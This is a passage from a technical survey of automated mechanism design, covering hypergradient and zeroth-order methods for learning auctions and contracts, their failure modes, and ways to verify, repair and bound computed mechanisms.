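**φ(x) = (1/ε) × the sum over j of [uⱼ(xⱼ + ε(xⱼ − xⱼ*), x₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(x)],**

which adds up what each agent would gain by moving slightly further away from x*. In the second game, agent i's payoff is φ − uᵢ + δR. For small ε, the slopes of φ are close to V + Jᵀ(x − x*), and subtracting uᵢ removes V. The new equilibrium therefore satisfies, approximately,

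**Jᵀ(x − x*) + δ ∂R/∂x = 0,**

which is the system that the hypergradient needs. In the example, the corrected game with δ = 0.01 raises the purchases by 0.00375 and 0.0025, and step 3 then gives −0.375 and −0.25, as it should.

The guarantee assumes that the original game is strongly monotone, a stricter form of the condition that gave the content platform's auxiliary game a single equilibrium. The first and second derivatives of the agents' payoffs and of revenue must also change at bounded rates. The second game is well behaved only near x*, so the solver has to start there and δ has to be small. Under these assumptions, the method finds a mechanism whose hypergradient has a length of order ε after about N²/ε² gradient evaluations for N agents, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² factor is the number of updates to the mechanism. The N² factor arises because each of the N payoffs in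 the second game contains all N original payoffs. Games with a symmetric Jacobian need only about N/ε² evaluations.

If agents face linear constraints, revenue can have kinks where a constraint starts or stops binding. For this case, Ho and colleagues prove a slower convergence rate for a weaker notion of stationarity, assuming that the algorithm correctly identifies which constraints bind.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) gave an earlier first-order method with a bound slightly worse than N²/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 times as many evaluations. Ho and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, say that its method applies only when the agents do not affect each other's incentives.

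### Learning an auction

Ho and colleagues test the method on auctions with two bidders, where the winner of an item pays his own bid. Neural networks turn the bids into the probabilities that each bidder wins and that the seller keeps the item. Each bidder's strategy is also a small neural network, which turns values into bids. Before training, the mechanism network learns to imitate a first-price auction, and the bidders start by bidding their true values. For the single-item auctions, solving the second game takes 30,000 gradient steps each time. Revenue is an average over 10,000 random draws of the bidders' values.

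| Setting | Learned auction | Truthful benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One item, both values uniform on [0, 1] | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) |
| One item, values uniform on [0, 4/3] and [0, 4/5] | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) |
| Two items, every value uniform on [0, 1] | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) |

GemNet is a neural network that learns truthful auctions, and nobody knows a formula for the optimum in the two-item case.

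The learned auctions earn 96% to 97% of the benchmarks. In the symmetric case, training started from a first-price auction that earns 0.333 and closed about 85% of the gap to the optimum of 0.417. But a seller who knew that the optimal auction was a first-price auction with a reserve could have reached that optimum by searching over the reserve alone. In the two-item case, selling each item in its own optimal auction earns 0.833. The learned auction earns only 0.009 more than this by selling the items together, while GemNet earns 0.045 more.

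These tests measure how closely the method approaches a known upper bound. They do not include a setting where a non-truthful auction can beat every truthful one, like the constructed example that earned 0.472. Ho and colleagues also change the auction rule between training and reporting. During training, the probability of winning varies smoothly with the bids, but the reported figures come from giving each item to whoever has the highest score. Bids that are in equilibrium under the smooth rule may not be in equilibrium under the highest-score rule.

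The new method has a clearer advantage over the alternatives. In all three settings, it reached higher revenue in less time than both exact hypergradients and a method that uses only revenue values. Its running-time advantage over exact hypergradients grew with the number of bidders.

### A network that predicts the equilibrium

A principal who has to design many mechanisms of the same kind can avoid solving each game. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* trains a neural network to map a payoff table to the equilibrium, then freezes the network and differentiates through it instead of using the implicit function theorem. A second network, the mechanism generator, takes a problem description as input and outputs the rules.

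Differentiating through the equilibrium requires one that is unique and changes gradually with the payoffs. The paper's rule of picking the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives a unique one because the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set. With a tolerance of 0.01, this equilibrium changes at a bounded rate as the payoffs change. Without any tolerance, the set can shrink to a single point, and the derivative may not exist. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is never the one most favourable to the principal, since expected revenue is highest at a corner of the set. The same construction works for coarse correlated equilibria.

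In the contract experiments, two agents have between 2 and 16 actions each, and the principal sees one of 2 to 10 outcomes. Costs, outcome probabilities and outcome values are random. One generator handles all sizes. The table gives the principal's average gain over paying nothing, first with the equilibrium from the network and then with one from an exact solver.

| Equilibrium | Gain according to the network | Gain according to the exact solver | Contracts at least as good as paying nothing (exact solver) |
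|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 75% |

With correlated equilibria, four-fifths of the gain disappears when the exact solver computes the equilibria, and almost half of the contracts are worse than no contract. The paper suggests that the generator may have learned to exploit errors in the equilibrium network. Training rewards the generator for games whose predicted equilibrium is profitable, so it also rewards games that appear profitable only because a prediction error favours the principal. The paper suggests retraining the equilibrium network on the games that the generator produces.

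The proposals are still useful as starting points, since a local search of 400 evaluations from each raised the exact gains to 0.29 and 0.52. In a second task, the generator set taxes so that agents would spread their jobs across machines, and the average reduction in finishing time fell from 0.34 to 0.10 under the exact solver. The method is fast for games of the trained sizes, but the size of the payoff table again limits it to a few agents.

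### Searching without derivatives

A *zeroth-order* method uses only the revenue at different mechanisms. In the pricing game, revenue is 0.2852 at a price of 0.31 and 0.2745 at 0.29. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives about 0.53, the hypergradient at 0.3. With many parameters, the principal changes all of them at once in a random direction, measures the change in revenue and takes a step along that direction proportional to the change.

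Such a method is the natural choice if the principal does not know the agents' payoffs. Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, simulate a planner who sets tolls on the Sioux Falls road network to reduce congestion. The planner does not know how many people travel between each pair of places and only observes the traffic under two sets of tolls in each round. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (2020) applies the idea to live auctions. The seller sets the reserve slightly above its current level in some auctions and slightly below in others, then moves it towards the more profitable side. This suits a single parameter whose revenue curve has one peak, a shape the paper finds to be common in practice.

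The drawback is that the method needs many rounds. In the analysis by Maheshwari and colleagues, the squared length of the hypergradient after T rounds is of order d/√T for d parameters, so reaching a length of ε takes about d²/ε⁴ rounds. Ignoring constants, with ten parameters and ε = 0.1 that is a million rounds, while a method that knows the hypergradient needs about a hundred steps.

Zeroth-order methods can also work better when the principal knows the payoffs, because derivatives taken separately for each type of agent can miss part of a price change's effect on revenue. Suppose a buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1] and the price is 0.5. The derivative of revenue with respect to price is 1 if the buyer's value is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so the average derivative is 0.5. But expected revenue at price p is p(1 − p), whose slope at 0.5 is zero, because a higher price also loses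 the buyers whose values are just above the old price. A zeroth-order method that compares expected revenue at 0.49 and 0.51 accounts for these lost buyers.

Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, compare this approach with derivatives of a slightly smoothed inner problem, and both with 10,000 mechanisms spread evenly over the parameter space. Their mechanisms are truthful, so the inner problem is a planning problem rather than a game. Revenue from selling identical items one after another was:

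| Bidders | Items | 10,000 spread-out mechanisms | Zeroth-order | Smoothed derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.472 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.608 | 0.678 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.714 | 1.063 | 1.074 |

Smoothed derivatives did better in most of the auctions with unequal bidders, and the zeroth-order method did better in all eight scheduling problems. Each zeroth-order run took less than 12 minutes. Smoothed derivatives took up to about an hour in the auctions, and the spread-out search took up to 32 hours. The search beat the gradient methods mainly in the smallest problems, where those methods probably stopped at poor local optima. Curry and colleagues therefore also use a coarse search to choose several starting points for the gradient methods.

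### Where the gradient stops

All the convergence guarantees above are for *stationary points*, where the hypergradient is close to zero. Such a point may be the best mechanism, a minor local peak or part of a flat region with no revenue. The norm of the hypergradient does not show how far revenue is below the maximum.

The guarantees assume a strongly monotone game, which also excludes the problematic agents from earlier sections. In such a game, each agent's payoff is strongly concave in its own action, so a single non-concave payoff violates the assumption. This follows from comparing two profiles that differ only in that agent's action. Ordinary concavity is not enough either, because the agent's response can still jump, and *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) recalls that the principal's objective may then have no stationary point. For the buyer who values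 a unit at exactly 0.5, a gradient search raises the price past 0.5, where the hypergradient is zero, and stops with no revenue.

For auctions, Ho and colleagues assume that the game is strongly monotone only within some fixed distance of every local equilibrium. If the search starts close to one of these equilibria, changes the mechanism in small enough steps, and starts each new solve from the previous solution, it follows a single smooth branch of local equilibria. The hypergradient is then well defined even if the game has several equilibria, but agents may not stay on the branch.

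The supplier with two efficient output levels illustrates the problem. Suppose the principal values each unit at 2 and starts at a price of 1.4, and the supplier starts at his best response of 3.05 units. The hypergradient is about −3, so the principal lowers the price.

| Price | Output on the branch | Revenue on the branch | Revenue if the supplier picks his best output | Supplier's gain from switching |
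|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.05 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 or 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.99 | 3.29 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 4.40 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2.84 | 5.68 | 1.79 | 1.98 |

Nothing indicates the true optimum when the search passes it at a price of 1. The search ends at a price of zero, the same false optimum that the zero-slope condition gave earlier.

The search still fails if the supplier's problem is solved globally at every step. It steps over the drop at a price of 1, and the hypergradient on the lower branch is about −0.9, so the principal keeps lowering the price and ends at zero with a payoff of 1.79.

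### How failure shows up in a run

If training follows a branch past the point where agents would leave it, the usual training curves don't show it. Revenue rises smoothly, and the slopes of all payoffs stay near zero. Only a search for distant deviations, such as the one used for the last column of the table, detects the problem.

When the search solves the agents' game globally, a jump appears as a sudden loss that the hypergradient did not predict. For the supplier, the hypergradient at a price of 1.01 predicts that lowering the price to 0.99 will raise revenue by about 0.06, but revenue falls by 1.96. A principal can detect this by comparing the predicted and actual changes at every step, and can recover by storing the best mechanism so far and returning to it.

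A branch can also end. The supplier has two peaks at prices between −0.54 and 2.54, and only one outside this range. If a search raises the price while the supplier is at the lower peak, that peak disappears at 2.54 and his output jumps from 1.42 to 3.15. Before the jump, his response to a small price change grows from 0.13 units per unit of price at a price of 1 to 0.23 at 2 and 0.92 at 2.5, and it grows without limit as the price approaches 2.54. The peak also flattens, so the inner solver needs more and more steps. In a run, the hypergradients become large and erratic and solution times rise before the output jumps.

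Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* that small changes to the problem cannot always remove such points. If the usual regularity conditions held at every mechanism, the inner problem would always have the same number of local optima. A problem with two local optima at one mechanism and one at another must therefore violate the conditions somewhere in between. After a small random change to the inner problem, the conditions hold at almost every mechanism, but the hypergradient formulas are unreliable throughout a neighbourhood of each exception, and a search can easily enter that neighbourhood.

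A principal can instead smooth out the jumps. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a fixed algorithm with a fixed starting point, not as someone who always finds his best action, and averages the principal's objective over small random changes to the mechanism. For the supplier who does find his best output, averaging over price changes with standard deviation 0.05 turns the drop at a price of 1 into a steep slope. A search that starts at 1.4 then stops at about 1.09 and earns 2.74 instead of 3, but a small error in the price no longer costs the principal two-thirds of its revenue.

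## Checking a computed mechanism

Every method above returns a mechanism, a prediction of what the agents will do, and a revenue figure that is reliable only if the prediction is right. For example, the gradient search that followed the supplier's false peak ended at a revenue of 5.68, but his best response would bring in 1.79. Checking a result is usually easier than computing it, and an outsider can do it with only the mechanism and the predicted behaviour. The check should use a different solver, because the original one may repeat its errors.

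### Searching for the best deviation

An agent's gain from deviating is the payoff of his best action, with everyone else's actions held fixed, minus the payoff of his predicted action. The predicted actions form an ε-equilibrium, where ε is the largest such gain over all agents.

The search has to cover the whole action set and let the agent change everything he controls at once. The creators on the content platform, for example, gained only by raising quality and withholding together. Similarly, suppose a worker has ten hours. Task A takes six hours and earns him 0.06 after costs, while tasks B and C take five hours each and earn him 0.04 each. If he is doing A, nothing else fits, and swapping A for B or C lowers his payoff. Replacing A with both B and C raises it to 0.08.

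A search for profitable deviations gives only a lower bound on ε, because it may miss a better one. Showing that no agent can gain more than ε requires an upper bound on each agent's best payoff. This bound can come from a fine grid with a limit on how much the payoff varies between grid points, from an algebraic identity, or from a solver that returns a bound along with its answer.

### When the test is itself hard

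With many tasks, the worker's problem is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a near-optimal contract for such a worker together with his exact best response. An approximate test is still possible, because fast algorithms can find a set of tasks worth at least 99% as much to the worker as the best set. If such an algorithm finds a set worth 0.08, the worker can earn at most about 0.0808, so he can gain at most about 0.0208 over his current 0.06.

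Without a time limit, the difficulty of finding the agent's best response depends on how the tasks interact. Feldman notes that an agent with share α answers a demand query in which task i has price cᵢ/α. If the tasks are gross substitutes, the agent can find his best response by repeatedly adding the task with the largest net gain, until no remaining task is worth its price. For many other types of project, under standard complexity assumptions, no method that looks up the value of one set of tasks at a time can find the best response in a reasonable number of steps.

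Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* that finding a data seller's best price schedule, given the other sellers' schedules, is NP-hard. In their model, several sellers offer datasets to buyers with fixed budgets, who spend first on the data that gives them the most value per dollar. A seller may split her dataset into parts and charge a different price per unit for each. Her revenue can rise in steps as she enlarges the parts, and the parts must add up to one dataset, so choosing their sizes can encode the problem of using given groups of three to cover each item in a set exactly once.

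Ray Chaudhury and colleagues therefore test only deviations to a single price per unit. Their *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which any seller could raise her revenue this way. They prove that a set of price schedules with a ratio of at most 2 always exists. In all their simulations, with up to 20 buyers and 25 sellers, the ratio was 1.

A ratio of 1 does not rule out better price schedules. Suppose one seller charges 1 for her dataset, and two buyers with budgets of 1 and 3 value both sellers' data equally. The other seller's best single price is 2, which earns her 2. She could earn about 2.9 by selling 90% of her dataset at just under 1 per unit and the rest at 12 per unit. Both buyers would buy the cheap part, and the richer one would spend her last 1.1 on the expensive part. A reported ε should therefore come with a description of the deviations tested. Testing a restricted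 set of deviations is reasonable if the sellers can't find complicated schedules either.

### Comparing the gain with the stakes

Behaviour can change a lot even when ε is small. The table shows three computed solutions from the running examples, each with a small error.

| Computed solution | Largest gain from deviating | Revenue claimed | Revenue once the agents settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buyers each buy 0.40 units at a price of 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
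| The supplier makes 3 units at a price of 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Both workers work for a share of 18.3% each | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0 |

The buyers' payoffs are strongly concave, so a buyer who can gain at most ε by deviating is within √ε of his best response, here 0.05 units. The supplier's payoff has two peaks of almost equal height, so he cuts his output from 3 to 1 for a gain of 0.002. The workers gain little from shirking, but once one of them shirks, the other is better off shirking too.

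The size of a gain relative to the agent's payoff also matters. The workers' gain of 0.01 is only 1% of the project's value, but it raises a worker's payoff by more than a third, from 0.027 to 0.037. Doron-Arad and colleagues measure ε relative to the agent's payoff, so it doesn't depend on the currency. They cite an example by Constantinos Daskalakis in which one player could raise a payoff of $1 million to $1.1 million and another could turn a loss of $50,000 into a gain of $50,000. Both would be $100,000 better off, but the second has a much stronger reason to switch. A ratio is of little use when the payoff is near zero or negative, so it is best to report both the gain itself and its ratio to the payoff.

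No single threshold for ε is safe in every game because, as *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) points out, some games have ε-equilibria far from every exact equilibrium, however small ε is. Within any one game, the ε-equilibria do approach the exact ones as ε shrinks. A more direct check is to start from the best deviation, let the agents respond to each other in turn until none wants to change strategy, and compute the revenue there, as in the last column of the table.

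### Repairing a contract for one agent

If the test finds a small gain, the principal can often repair the contract at a small cost. With one agent, it can use the repair from the action-grid method and hand him a further fraction γ of its margin Π, which is the value produced minus his pay. If he could gain at most δ by deviating, the principal keeps at least (1 − γ)(Π − δ/γ). With values scaled so that the project is worth at most 1, a simple choice is γ = √δ, which guarantees

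**(1 − √δ)(Π − √δ).**

With Π = 0.48 and δ = 0.0001, this is 0.99 × 0.47 = 0.465. The agent may still choose a different action, but that action will be nearly as good for the principal.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove this bound in *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020). They credit similar results for auctions to Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, to Dughmi and co-authors, and to Daskalakis and Weinberg.

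The fraction √δ depends on how payoffs are scaled, and it could exceed 1 if they are measured in dollars. The best choice is γ = √(δ/Π), which does not depend on the currency and guarantees (√Π − √δ)², or 0.466 in the example. For the supplier at a price of 0.999, with Π = 3.003 and δ = 0.002, the fraction is 2.6%, which raises the price to about 1.025. He then makes 3 units, and the principal earns 2.93 instead of 1.00.

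The repair needs an upper bound on the agent's gain. If the true gain in the first example is 0.001 instead of 0.0001, handing over 1% of the margin guarantees only 0.99 × 0.38 = 0.376. The repair can also reduce revenue by much more than the original error. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) applies it to a contract learned from samples. The contract's revenue is within 6ε of the best possible before the repair and within 6ε + 10√ε after it. For ε = 0.0001, these bounds are 0.0006 and 0.1006.

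Some loss is unavoidable when the margin is as small as δ. In an example by Dütting and colleagues (2020), with rounded numbers, an action costs the agent 0.985 and is worth 1 to the principal. The best exact contract earns 0.0099, while a contract that lets the agent gain 0.0033 by deviating seems to earn 0.0132, a third more.

### Why the repair fails for several agents

With several agents, the guarantee fails because the others may also react to the new contract. If the principal gives each of the two workers 10% of its margin, each worker's share rises from 18.3% to 24.7%. "Both work" is then an exact equilibrium that earns 0.405, but "nobody works" is still an equilibrium too. In the gross-substitutes projects of Ezra and colleagues, the best profile is an equilibrium at exactly one pair of shares, so it stops being an equilibrium if a repair changes either share.

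If each agent only works or shirks, the principal does not need this repair. It can recompute the cheapest exact shares for the intended team, which are 20% each here and earn 0.48. When agents choose among many tasks, Dütting and colleagues (2025) provide a substitute for XOS projects, which include all submodular ones:

1. Start from shares αᵢ and a profile S in which no agent would do better by quitting altogether. If agent i's tasks cost cᵢ in total, they add at least cᵢ/αᵢ to the chance of success.
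2. In an XOS project, these contributions sum to at most f(S), so the sum of cᵢ/αᵢ is at most f(S).
3. Multiply every share by some γ above 1. The potential of S, which is f(S) minus the sum of cᵢ/(γαᵢ), is then at least (1 − 1/γ) f(S).
4. The profile with the highest potential is an equilibrium, and its chance of success is at least its potential, so at least (1 − 1/γ) f(S).

If the original shares add up to A, the best choice is γ = 1/√A, and the principal earns at least (1 − √A)² f(S). For A = 0.04 this is 0.64 f(S), two-thirds of the original 0.96 f(S). For A = 0.25 it is 0.25 f(S), a third of the original 0.75 f(S). This loss does not vanish as the original error shrinks, as it does in the repair for one agent, but the starting profile can be far from an equilibrium, provided nobody wants to quit. The guarantee covers one equilibrium of the new contract. For submodular projects, the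 same paper's extension of the Doubling Lemma covers every equilibrium.

### Bounding the optimum from above

Showing that a mechanism's revenue is near-optimal requires comparing it with the optimal revenue, which is usually unknown. A *relaxation* of the problem drops some of the constraints, so its optimum is at least as high as the true one. The mechanism therefore earns at least a fraction of the optimal revenue equal to its own revenue divided by the relaxation's optimum. This calculation must use the relaxation's global optimum or an upper bound on it, because a local optimum can be lower than the true optimum.

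The simplest relaxation ignores incentives. If every agent can do nothing at no cost, and payments are never negative, no agent has a negative payoff in equilibrium, so the principal earns at most the maximum welfare W, the highest value of f(S) minus total cost. For the two workers whose efforts reinforce each other, W is 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, so the contract that earns 0.48 achieves at least 85% of the optimum. For the two workers at the start of the report, W is 0.25, which equals the firm's revenue from paying one worker, so that contract is optimal and no search over shares is needed.

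Deng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs*, show how loose this bound can be for one agent with n tasks. If the project is subadditive, the optimum is at least W/n, whatever the costs. With 20 tasks, a contract that earns 10% of W could still be optimal, so a low ratio does not prove that a contract is bad. A cutting-plane method gives tighter bounds. Each round yields an upper bound on revenue if the solver finds the global optimum.

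Some algorithms also provide a bound on the optimum. For one agent with a fixed number of actions, where each outcome is a set of products sold, Dütting and colleagues (2020) compute a contract that earns at least as much as the best exact contract, and under which the agent's action is within δ of the agent's best. If this contract earns 0.48 with δ = 0.0001, the true optimum is at most 0.48 and the repaired contract earns at least 0.465, or 97% of that bound.

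### Recomputing under less favourable assumptions

Unless the principal can choose the equilibrium, the check should also cover the one with the lowest revenue. For a fixed mechanism, a linear program finds the lowest revenue over all coarse correlated equilibria. This is also a lower bound for pure, randomised and correlated equilibria, which are special cases. For the two workers, the lowest revenue is 0 with shares of 20% each and 0.144 with shares of 61% and 21%. The program has one unknown for each joint action, so it is practical only for small teams.

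The payoffs behind a mechanism are also estimates. At a share of 20%, a worker is indifferent when his colleague works, so if his true cost is even slightly above 0.12, he stops. Larger shares buy a margin of error:

| Share promised to each worker | Cost error that "both work" survives | Revenue if both work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.480 |
| 21% | 5% | 0.464 |
| 22% | 10% | 0.448 |

If contracts pay by outcome, the probabilities matter too. Dütting and colleagues (2020) show that if every estimated probability is within 1% of the true one, the agent's possible gain is at most 0.02 higher than calculated, and revenue is at most 0.02 lower. With ten actions and outcomes that each have a probability of at least 1%, their theorem guarantees that accuracy with 95% confidence from about 32 million observations of each action. The number is this large mainly because it grows with the inverse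 square of the permitted error, so allowing a 10% error would reduce it to about 320,000. It also grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest outcome.

Agents may also misjudge their own best response. For one agent and a subadditive project, Deng and colleagues give an algorithm with an accuracy parameter ε, chosen by the principal. If the agent's choice gives him a payoff within τ of his best, the contract earns at least (1 − ε) times the optimum minus 3τ/ε. With an optimum of 0.48 and τ = 0.0001, the best choice is ε = 0.025, which guarantees 0.456. A smaller ε would give a worse guarantee, because the loss of 3τ/ε from the agent's errors would grow by more than the approximation loss would shrink.
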